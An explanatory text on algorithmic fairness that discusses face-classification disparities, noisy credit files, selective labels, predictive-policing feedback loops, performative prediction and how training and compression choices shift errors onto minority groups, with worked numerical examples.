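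Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, which might have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were about as good as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The three products misclassified 23.8, 36.0 and 33.1 per cent of darker-skinned women there. All three classified every lighter-skinned South African woman correctly, but this is weak evidence because there were only about 27 of them, and software with a true error rate of 10 per cent would classify all 27 correctly about 6 per cent of the time.

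The study provides stronger evidence of a difference in performance than of its cause. None of the companies had disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. They also point out that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the disparity has since decreased, so the 2017 figures are not a reliable description of current products. A smaller gap in gender classification would not show that police software now matches faces equally well across groups, because matching faces is a different task and can produce different errors. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification and verification to later work.

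The encyclopedia also describes research that traced part of the problem to celebrity photographs in the training data. Famous women tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the software learned to treat makeup as a sign that a face was female and did worse on women who were not famous. Male celebrities differ less from other men in their use of makeup, so the software worked better for men. Equal numbers of male and female celebrities would not have prevented this, because the women in the data were not typical of women in general. This explanation accounts most directly for the gap between women and men. It would explain the much larger errors for darker-skinned women only if they differed more in appearance from the celebrities in the training data than lighter-skinned women did.

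### Good risks without the records to show it

Even a large sample of typical people is of limited use if their files contain little that is relevant to the outcome. Group A is the 1,000 applicants in the bank's trial, of whom 200 defaulted. The model gave 200 applicants a score of 0.6 and the other 800 a score of 0.1. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 will default, but nothing in their files distinguishes those who will default from those who won't, so the model gives everyone 0.2. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

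If the bank refuses anyone who scores above one half, it refuses 200 people in A and nobody in B. If a default costs the bank six times as much as a lost customer, however, the threshold falls to one seventh, or about 0.14. The bank still lends to 800 people in A, but it now refuses everyone in B, including the 800 who would have repaid. Poor information about a group can therefore help its members get loans when lenders are lenient, but exclude them when lenders are strict enough to refuse the group's average member.

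The philosopher David Gray Grant calls a closely related problem "evidentiary unfairness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts failure to repay loans, so a poor person who would repay has difficulty showing it.

A credit file can describe a person poorly in two ways. It may be nearly empty, so the lender falls back on an average, or it may contain accurate facts that suggest the wrong conclusion about this particular person. Correcting errors in the file would help in neither case. The problem can occur even when the model gets the group's average exactly right, because applicants who are better than average still have no way to stand out.

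### How noisy credit files affect lending

The clearest measurements of this problem come from American credit files. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that 2.7 per cent of adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8 per cent had a record too sparse or too old for the scoring model to use. The report also lowers the bureau's widely cited estimate of adults without a record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million.

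Many more people have a credit score based on a thin file, meaning one with few accounts or a short history. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, explains that one or two late payments can lower such a score disproportionately, even if they happened years ago.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well a commercial score predicted default among US mortgage applicants, using data on 50 million consumers. For applicants whose mortgage never went ahead, they checked whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on other loans within two years. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for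 the rest.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the gap came from the model or from the credit files. If the problem was too few minority applicants, giving their cases more weight should narrow the gap. If credit history predicted default differently in each group, training a separate model for each group should narrow it. They tried both with 364,979 applicants and up to 219 features, using simple and advanced models, and the gap barely changed.

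The contents of the files explained more of the gap in AUC, about half of it. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. It also predicted less well for people with a serious past default and for those who had never had a mortgage. Minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have each of these kinds of file. The estimate of half comes from a rough decomposition, which does not show that adding accounts to someone's file would make that person equally predictable.

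Noise affects lending because a sensible lender gives less weight to a score it cannot trust. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with the credit score as the only signal, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk is

(hs + h₀μ) / (h + h₀)

Here s is the risk that the score indicates and μ is the average risk in the applicant's group. The weight h is one divided by the variance of the score's noise, and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true risk within the group. If the two variances are equal for majority applicants, someone who scores 10 points better than the group average is estimated to be 5 points better than that average.

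Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants, which makes its variance 4.8 times as high. If true risk varies as much in both groups, a minority applicant who scores 10 points better than average is predicted to be only 1.7 points better. This is an example of evidentiary unfairness. The lender does not need to rate minority applicants lower on average, and may respond to how little information a file contains without knowing anyone's race.

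In the full simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise across groups would cut disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the rise in minority approvals would come from lenders refusing fewer people to whom it made economic sense to lend. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including normally distributed risk and noise, but the model's estimates of the gap in precision are close to the direct measurements.

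Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better modelling. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. This is partly compatible with the earlier finding, since a better model may extract more from a thin file and still learn less from it than from a thick one. But the two studies differ on how much useful information existing scores leave unused, and so on how much lenders could improve their predictions without new records.

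*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a payment within four years, compared with 47 per cent of white borrowers. On average, then, the score understated the difference between the groups in their risk of falling behind.

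Noise could produce this pattern even if the score were not biased against anyone. Some people reach 650 because the score happens to overstate their creditworthiness, and this is more common in a group whose average risk is higher. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show the same effect. A lender could restore calibration by treating a Black borrower's 650 as a lower score, if the law allowed it. That would make things worse for the 39 per cent who kept up their payments, who already had no way to show beforehand that they would.

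### Whether more data is the remedy

When a group is small or the sample is skewed, data on more of the underrepresented people would help. When the features are uninformative, lenders need different facts about each person, but these do not always help. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which traditional credit files often omit, and the gap in accuracy between groups did not shrink. One likely reason is that people who fall behind on payday loans tend to be behind on their other debts too, so the new records add little new information.

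Longer credit histories can widen the score gaps between groups. Bakker and colleagues found that gaps by race, parental income and home town widened as credit files grew, because the files then recorded more missed payments. The most common of these were unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to debt collectors. Fuller files may still help the people in a group who pay reliably, while lowering the group's average score.

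Some of the uncertainty may also come from future events, such as job losses, that past payment records cannot show. Blattner and Nelson cite evidence that the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more exposed to recessions.

The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) lists people with no credit record or a thin file among those most likely to benefit from "alternative data", meaning information from outside the usual credit files. But they may have to give up more privacy than other borrowers, sharing bank account or rent payment records to get a loan that someone with a long credit history can get without them. Sharing may be voluntary at first, but once most reliable applicants do it, lenders can start to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

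With face recognition, better data can also make a harmful use more effective. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation which found that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be subject to searches. Police can thus use the software often on a group even if few of its members appear in the data developers use to test it. More photographs of darker-skinned people might reduce false matches. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, newer critics argue that these systems subject poor people to excessive surveillance and threaten basic rights however accurate they are.

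Finding a disparity takes far less data than removing it. Buolamwini and Gebru found one with only 1,270 photographs of public figures, which governments had already published under permissive licences. Training a model that works equally well for everyone may take photographs of many more people, most of whom would be private individuals.

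## Decisions that shape the data they are judged by

A bank can find out whether people repay only by lending to them, and a court can find out whether defendants reoffend on bail only if a judge releases them. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for people who received a favourable decision. The bank normally has to learn from the loans it chose to make. In its trial, it avoided this problem by lending to all 1,000 applicants, which led to 200 defaults.

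### What the records leave out

Let Z = 1 for applicants who got a loan. The bank's records show P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = 1), the default rate among borrowers with features x. To judge new applicants, the bank needs P(Y = 1 | X = x), the rate among everyone with those features, which may differ.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Loan officers interview them all and lend to the 50 who seem reliable, of whom 5 default. If 25 of the other 50 would have defaulted, the true default rate is 30 per cent, but the rate in the records is 10 per cent. A model trained on these records and used in place of the officers would lend to all 100, predicting 10 defaults when 30 would occur. If the officers had instead refused the other 50 out of prejudice, perhaps only 5 of them would have defaulted, but the records would be the same.

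The recorded default rate is correct if, among people with the same features, getting a loan is unrelated to whether they would default. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails when loan officers act on something that is not in the file. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of a loan, a condition called overlap. If the bank never lent to people with a certain kind of file, it has no outcomes for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail without overlap, even when no relevant information is missing from the files.

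Selective labels also make it hard to test a finished model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlending company. Repayment data showed who was right when the model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, but there was no such data when the model would have approved someone they had refused.

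This affects fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose a new model would approve 500 people in group A and 500 in group B. Officers had already lent to 480 of those in A, of whom 48 defaulted, and to 400 of those in B, of whom 40 defaulted. The recorded default rate is therefore 10 per cent in both groups. But the remaining 20 people in A and 100 in B might all repay or all default, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9.6 to 13.6 per cent in A and from 8 to 28 per cent in B.

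D'Amour points out that a loan to someone who defaults appears in the records and loses the lender money, whereas refusing someone who would have repaid leaves no record of the mistake and mainly harms the applicant. A lender that looks only at its recorded losses will therefore miss the mistakes that harm applicants most.

### Lenient and strict judges

Decision-makers often disagree, and their disagreements reveal some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns 100 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return to court. To see how a model would do at the strict judge's release rate, an analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest.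 The outcomes of the remaining 70 are all known. If 7 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants, which is why random assignment matters. It also assumes that defendants behave the same way whichever judge released them. The comparison can't be used to assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. In the example, nobody knows how the 10 defendants whom the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released, and the model might have released some of them.

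D'Amour describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the uncertainty further. They pool the outcomes from both arms of a randomised trial, in which people decide with or without help from AI, instead of using only the more lenient arm. They can still only put bounds on how a model would perform if it made the decisions alone.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all white and all Black defendants, including those detained. They concluded that discrimination explained about two thirds of the gap in release rates. Their definition of discrimination covers both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

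Studies of this kind depend on assumptions that can fail. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for researchers, requires that being assigned to a judge affects the outcome only through the decision under study. A judge who releases more people and also orders more supervision would violate this assumption. Many studies also assume that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release. This fails if one judge is stricter on drug cases and another on assaults. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows that exact estimates depend on the decision-makers using unrecorded information uniformly. Otherwise, the paper's method gives a range of estimates.

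### Models that are fair only on the records

A developer might try to remove unfairness by adjusting the model to meet a common criterion such as equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In the bank's terms, this means equal false positive rates. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can meet this criterion on the records and still violate it among all applicants.

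Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay a loan, with the same spread of credit scores. The bank used to approve all 100 in A, but in B it approved only the 50 with the highest scores and a random 10 of the other 50. A developer now sets a separate score threshold for each group, so that 80 per cent of the recorded repayers in each group pass. This approves 80 people in A and 48 of the 60 recorded repayers in B, all from the top half. Among all the applicants who would repay, the approval rate is 80 per cent in A and 48 per cent in B.

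Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". Because the bank demanded more of B in the past, the borrowers from B in its records who repaid have unusually high scores. The developer then sets B's threshold too high, which harms the same group again. The theorem gives conditions under which this happens, so it does not imply that every fairness adjustment on selected data fails this way.

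The developer can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people the old policy tended to exclude. The 10 lower-scoring people in B had a one in five chance of approval, so each should count as five. The records then represent all 100 repayers, and the developer will choose the right threshold. This correction requires overlap, information about the whole applicant pool, and outcomes that are missing at random. Kallus and Zhou note that this last assumption may fail if some applicants go to another lender for reasons related to their creditworthiness.

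Records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians, illustrate the problem. Researchers used them to train a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it would target 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the figure stayed at 11 per cent for white people but rose to 14 per cent for Black people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people.

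These figures depend on Kallus and Zhou's strong assumption that people stopped in a precinct were like other residents of the same race there, including in the reasons officers gave for suspicion. But officers are supposed to stop people because they stand out. The case study is therefore better evidence that the choice of population matters than it is of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would have targeted.

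### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In these examples, the old decisions were made before anyone trained the model. But when a model's decisions produce the data for its next version, an error can sustain itself.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have one crime per day. Past records happen to show 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. Every morning, the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and they record a crime only if the patrol is there.

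| After | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 365 days | 376 | 10 | 97% |

Every entry is true, and a forecast that tomorrow's recorded crime will be in North is correct every day. The police could not learn from the records that South has just as much crime. If they instead split their patrols in proportion to the records, the accidental ratio of 11 to 10 would tend to persist but not grow.

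Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the proportional policy as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each district. The proportions of the colours represent the current belief about where crime occurs. Each day, a ball is drawn and put back, and the patrol goes to the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

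With equal crime rates, North's share of police time eventually settles at a level that depends on early luck. This long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial counts. Starting from counts of 11 and 10, the average is 52 per cent, and about 95 per cent of runs end between 32 and 73 per cent.

If the crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. When a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give that district about 52 per cent of them. In this model, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol whatever the starting counts, so the bias in the initial records fades, but the exaggeration of a small real difference remains.

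The urn misrepresents crime rates because the number of crimes the police find in a district depends on both the crime rate and the number of visits. Discarding some of the findings corrects this. If 90 per cent of patrols go to North, the police leave out of the records 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in South. If the crime rates are a in North and b in South, the records then grow in the ratio 0.9 × a × 0.1 to 0.1 × b × 0.9, which equals a to b.

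This only works if patrols sometimes visit both districts. Under the policy in the table, all patrols go to North, so the police would discard every new record and learn nothing. The overlap condition applies here too, since a decision-maker cannot correct for places it never looks at or people it never accepts.

Residents' reports of crime do not depend on patrols, so they weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7 per cent of them to the first area. When the urn model used only crimes that patrols discovered, it sent every patrol there. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives a long-run share of about 60 per cent, which is still too high but much closer to the proportional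 share.

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols and residents both reveal crime at its true rate. They acknowledge that their correction, which discards records in proportion to patrols, might not work otherwise. If residents of one district distrust the police and report less, or if officers make arrests more readily there, the correction will leave the resulting error in place.

### Simulated and observed loops

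The Oakland experiments used simulated crimes, as did the earlier study by Lum and Isaac (2016) that Ensign and colleagues built on. Lum and Isaac combined real police records with an artificial population of drug users based on health surveys, and found that PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting system, would keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

More recent studies also rely on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) presents a tool for studying long-term fairness and includes a policing loop with synthetic crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore and finds that feedback also concentrates patrols there, but without the bias against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. In the simulations, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, although its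 bias grew faster in most scenarios. Which groups a feedback loop harms therefore seems to depend on the city and its initial records.

The news outlet The Markup found that predictions from policing systems in use in the United States were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). This finding does not establish that feedback caused the disparity, because biased initial records, real differences in crime or differences in reporting could produce the same pattern.

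To detect a loop in the field, researchers would need to know where patrols went because of the model, and to compare the resulting records with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. They would also need to follow the system through several rounds of retraining. There have been randomised trials of predictive policing, including one that PredPol's developers published in 2015, but a trial that only compares crime under two patrol policies cannot detect a loop. The mathematics shows that a loop can occur under plausible conditions, but it is much less certain how strong such loops are in actual police departments.

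### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the two-district example, patrols changed the records but not the amount of crime. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to people it considers risky, and the higher payments may push some of them into default. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when drivers read that a road will be clear and fill it with traffic.

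Suppose that when the bank predicts a default risk of p for members of group A, a fraction 0.1 + 0.5p of them default. If it first predicts 10 per cent, then 15 per cent default. After retraining, it predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. The predictions approach 20 per cent, where 20 per cent default and retraining changes nothing. Members of group B have less in savings, so a higher interest rate raises their risk of default more, and a fraction 0.1 + 0.75p default. The predictions for group B settle at 40 per cent.

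Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. Let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on a distribution D. A model θ* is stable if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ.

In other words, when θ* is in use, no other available model fits the resulting data better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a unique stable point if the error measure has a suitable shape and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the loan example, each round halves the remaining distance for A and cuts it by a quarter for B. If every extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of default, the predictions would keep rising.

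The stable predictions in this example are calibrated within both groups, and an auditor would find that B defaults twice as often as A. But if the bank charged everyone the rate it offers to people with no predicted risk, 10 per cent of each group would default, so the whole difference comes from the predictions together with B's smaller savings.

### What stability does not guarantee

A stable model can do much worse than the best one, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They develop methods for finding the best model, called performatively optimal, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, since no other model does better on the data that a stable model's use produces.

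Even the optimal model may be bad for the people it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting a model to people as they are, from steering, which is changing people so that they are easier to predict. A lender whose terms drove everyone in a group into default could predict that group's defaults perfectly.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions that influence outcomes can be calibrated for every subgroup and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose a school's forecast determines each student's chance of passing. If the school tells every student that they have a 50 per cent chance, half will pass, and the forecast will be perfectly calibrated. If it had told them all that they were certain to pass, the forecast would have been just as well calibrated, and also right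 about every student.

Stable models can also be unfair. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two groups are equally qualified, but one has far more resources for raising its scores, for instance through coaching. In response, the model raises its threshold until it classifies everyone in the better-resourced group correctly. Its accuracy for the other group falls to 88 per cent, and all the errors are rejections of qualified people. It rejects nearly a quarter of that group's qualified members.

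In another of their examples, people leave a service that works badly for them. The smaller group starts at 30 per cent of users and shrinks until the stable model serves only the larger group. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with voice assistants. Non-native speakers who get poor results stop using the product, so the company collects even less of their speech. Average accuracy among the remaining users may rise as a result.

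*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender that retrains only on the people it accepted can keep refusing people who would have repaid. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the lender starts by accepting only the 10% who have a certain feature. The form of the model ties a higher score for people with the feature to a lower score for everyone else, so each repayment used in retraining lowers the scores of the other 90%, and the lender continues to refuse them. This happens even though the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

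Their remedy is to assume the worst, within limits, about the people the lender refused. In simulated lending based on American credit scores, this produced results close to those of a lender that could see every outcome. But the limits depend on how quickly repayment rates change from one kind of applicant to the next, which the lender cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate of change by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

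Feedback can also reduce inequality. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) proposes policies that use people's responses to a model to narrow the differences between groups over time. In the loan example, a bank could do this by offering B lower interest rates. It would have to give up a model that fits its current data well to get better data later.

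### Models trained on the output of other models

A similar loop can form when one model's decisions become the next model's training data. Suppose a firm trains a new hiring model on the shortlists its old model produced. If the old model wrongly rejected people with gaps in their employment, the new one will learn to do the same, and a test on the old shortlists will count those rejections as correct.

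Rare material can disappear when models that generate text are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1 per cent of a collection of texts are in a minority dialect, and a model trained on the collection reproduces that proportion on average. If it generates 100 texts to train its successor, the chance that none is in the dialect is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. In that case, a successor trained only on those texts could not produce the dialect. Larger samples delay the loss, but as long as each generation learns only from the last, the dialect's share will drift at random and, in 99 per cent of cases, eventually reach zero. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

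Fresh data can prevent this. If half of every new training set comes from human writers, who still use the dialect 1 per cent of the time, the dialect's expected share stays at 1 per cent, and it can return after a generation in which it was missing. The calculation shows why a small group's language is at greater risk than a large group's, even if nobody has treated the two differently. It does not show how much real language models lose in practice, because they do more than copy frequencies.

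## How a learning algorithm chooses a rule, and who bears its errors

Suppose a bank has none of the problems described so far. Its labels are correct, its files are plentiful and typical of future applicants, and its past decisions have not distorted the data. The bank still has to choose a rule, and that choice can put most of the mistakes on one group.

### Choosing among rules that fit

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the difficulty with someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. If the person has tried six kinds and disliked them all, four rules fit this experience perfectly, because each of the two untried kinds could be tasty or not. The bank's files on short job histories posed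 the same problem, which philosophers call underdetermination.

The standard way to choose is empirical risk minimisation. The developer fixes a set of candidate rules, called the model class, and the algorithm picks the rule h with the lowest average error on the training data:

L(h) = (past cases that h gets wrong) / (all past cases)

Most real systems replace the count of mistakes with a smoother measure, such as squared error. Whatever measure the developer picks is called the loss function.

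The justification, as Sterkenburg explains in *Values in Machine Learning*, is that a large enough sample will very probably lead the algorithm to a rule that is nearly as accurate on new cases as the best rule in the model class. This holds if the class is not too complex and if past and future cases come independently from the same distribution. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, stress that people have to supply the assumption of a single distribution, because a good test result cannot show that the next applicants will resemble the last ones. The guarantee also covers only average error, and it does not ensure that the model class contains a good rule or that the best rule in it works for every group.

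### Why every learner needs assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm can learn without such assumptions. In the careful form that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm would do well. In a textbook version, if an algorithm is trained on at most half of the possible cases, its expected error is at least a quarter for some distribution on which another algorithm would make no errors. The oatmeal example shows why, because whatever the learner predicts about the two untried bowls, one of the four remaining possibilities makes both predictions wrong, and a learner that predicted the opposite would be right about both.

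In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert drew a stronger conclusion, that all learning algorithms have the same average error across all possible problems. Any pair of guesses about the untried bowls is completely right in one of the four possibilities, half right in two and completely wrong in one, so its average error is 50 per cent.

This proves less than it seems to, because giving all four possibilities equal weight in the average amounts to assuming that the six bowls already tasted are no evidence about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that learning is impossible by definition in such a world, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to think we live in it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise calls the assumption misguided for real situations. The theorems therefore show that a bank's success depends on whether the assumptions built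 into its model class suit the problem, not that it might as well pick the rule with the most errors on its files. Even an assumption that suits most borrowers can be wrong about a minority.

### One rule for two groups

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan files, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The only feature is whether the applicant changed jobs in the past year, which half of each group did. In group A, 90 per cent of job changers defaulted and 90 per cent of the others repaid. In group B, whose members mostly change jobs for better pay, 90 per cent of job changers repaid and 90 per cent of the others defaulted.

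| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job change means default | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| A job change means repayment | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Everyone defaults | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone repays | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The first rule for A, the second for B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Without access to group membership, the bank can use only the first four rules, and empirical risk minimisation picks the first. That rule makes 1,800 mistakes, and half of them concern a tenth of the people. Ten times as many files would not change the choice. Equal numbers from each group would not help either, because all four rules would then have an overall error of 50 per cent, leaving the algorithm no basis for choosing among them.

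If the model can use group membership, mistakes about B fall from 900 to 100 without any increase in mistakes about A. But adding a column for the group may not be enough, because a model that only adds up weighted features cannot reverse the meaning of a job change for one group. At best, it can apply the first rule to A and give everyone in B the same prediction, which leaves B with a 50 per cent error rate. The bank needs a model that lets group and job change interact, or a separate model for each group.

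Real reversals are rarely this extreme. When Blattner and Nelson tried a separate model for each group in their mortgage data, the gap barely changed, so this kind of failure was not its main cause.

Using group membership in this way is controversial. American lending law forbids treating applicants differently because of their race or sex, which lawyers call disparate treatment, and it makes no general exception when doing so would make predictions more accurate. The strongest moral argument for using group membership draws on a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lazar and Stone. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. If B is disadvantaged, the bank's single rule is unfair by this standard.

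But two applicants with identical files would now get opposite decisions because of their group. Some members of B would also lose, because the new rule is wrong about the 100 of them whom the single rule judged correctly. The encyclopedia adds that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences, as when airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose less risk. The case for using group membership seems strong when a feature predicts opposite outcomes in the two groups, as it does here. It is weaker when the groups differ only slightly, because the gain in accuracy is smaller and the objection to being judged by one's race is just as strong.

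In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) identifies three sources of unequal error: the task, the limited sample and the model class. The bank's single rule is an example of the model class causing the gap, since the gap would persist with unlimited data. Than also proves that when the task is harder for one group, equal error rates require more errors than necessary in the other. If no rule could get below 20 per cent error in B, a rule with equal error rates would have to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of A too, even if A were perfectly predictable.

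Than's theorem about limited samples is weaker than the paper's description of it. Under the theorem, there is a noise-free problem for which the ratio between the groups' errors averages at least one quarter. Equal errors give a ratio of one, which satisfies this bound, so the theorem does not rule out equality.

### Design choices that move errors

Real models have many more features, but the same thing can happen when one group's cases contradict a pattern that holds for most of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A neural network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3 per cent of new photographs correctly on average, but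 only 60.0 per cent for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst. The network had partly learned to recognise the background, a spurious correlation that helps with most photographs but misleads when the bird and background don't match.

The researchers then tested a change of loss function. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

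ordinary: minimise the sum over groups g of (share of g) × (loss in g)

group-robust: minimise the largest loss in any group g

They also varied regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, here by penalising large weights. One task was to tell whether a celebrity's hair was blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs were of blond men.

| Training method | Penalty | Average accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
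|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group-robust | Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group-robust | Strong | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the network could fit every training photograph, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the choice of objective made no difference. With a strong penalty, it could no longer fit them all. Ordinary training then lost accuracy on the rare group, because fitting a few exceptions requires larger weights and barely lowers the average loss. Group-robust training did not allow this. On the bird photographs, the strong penalty cut worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell by less than two points.

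Language models, which read text as tokens (words and word fragments), show a similar effect. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) trained several versions of a 270-million-parameter model and found that a stronger penalty on large weights made it markedly worse at predicting rare tokens but hardly affected its predictions of common ones. This would matter for fairness if a group's names or dialect consisted largely of rare tokens.

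The type of model can also affect how unevenly errors fall across groups. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared four kinds of model that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On a dataset of 15.9 million answers, all four were less accurate for economically disadvantaged students, and the most accurate model had the largest gap between groups. Removing the component that represented the properties of individual questions eliminated both that model's accuracy advantage of about four points and its extra bias. The extra bias was small, however, as the gap ranged only from 0.018 to 0.023 across the four models on a scale from 0 to 1.

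More accurate models do not always have larger gaps between groups. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025), the best model combined high accuracy with low disparity. The study also found that the dataset, the model's architecture and the loss function all affected both measures.

### Compressing a finished model

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it needs less memory and computation to run, either by pruning (deleting weights) or by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits). In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95 per cent of the weights from a network that detected blond hair. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5 per cent for men and by 6.3 per cent for women.

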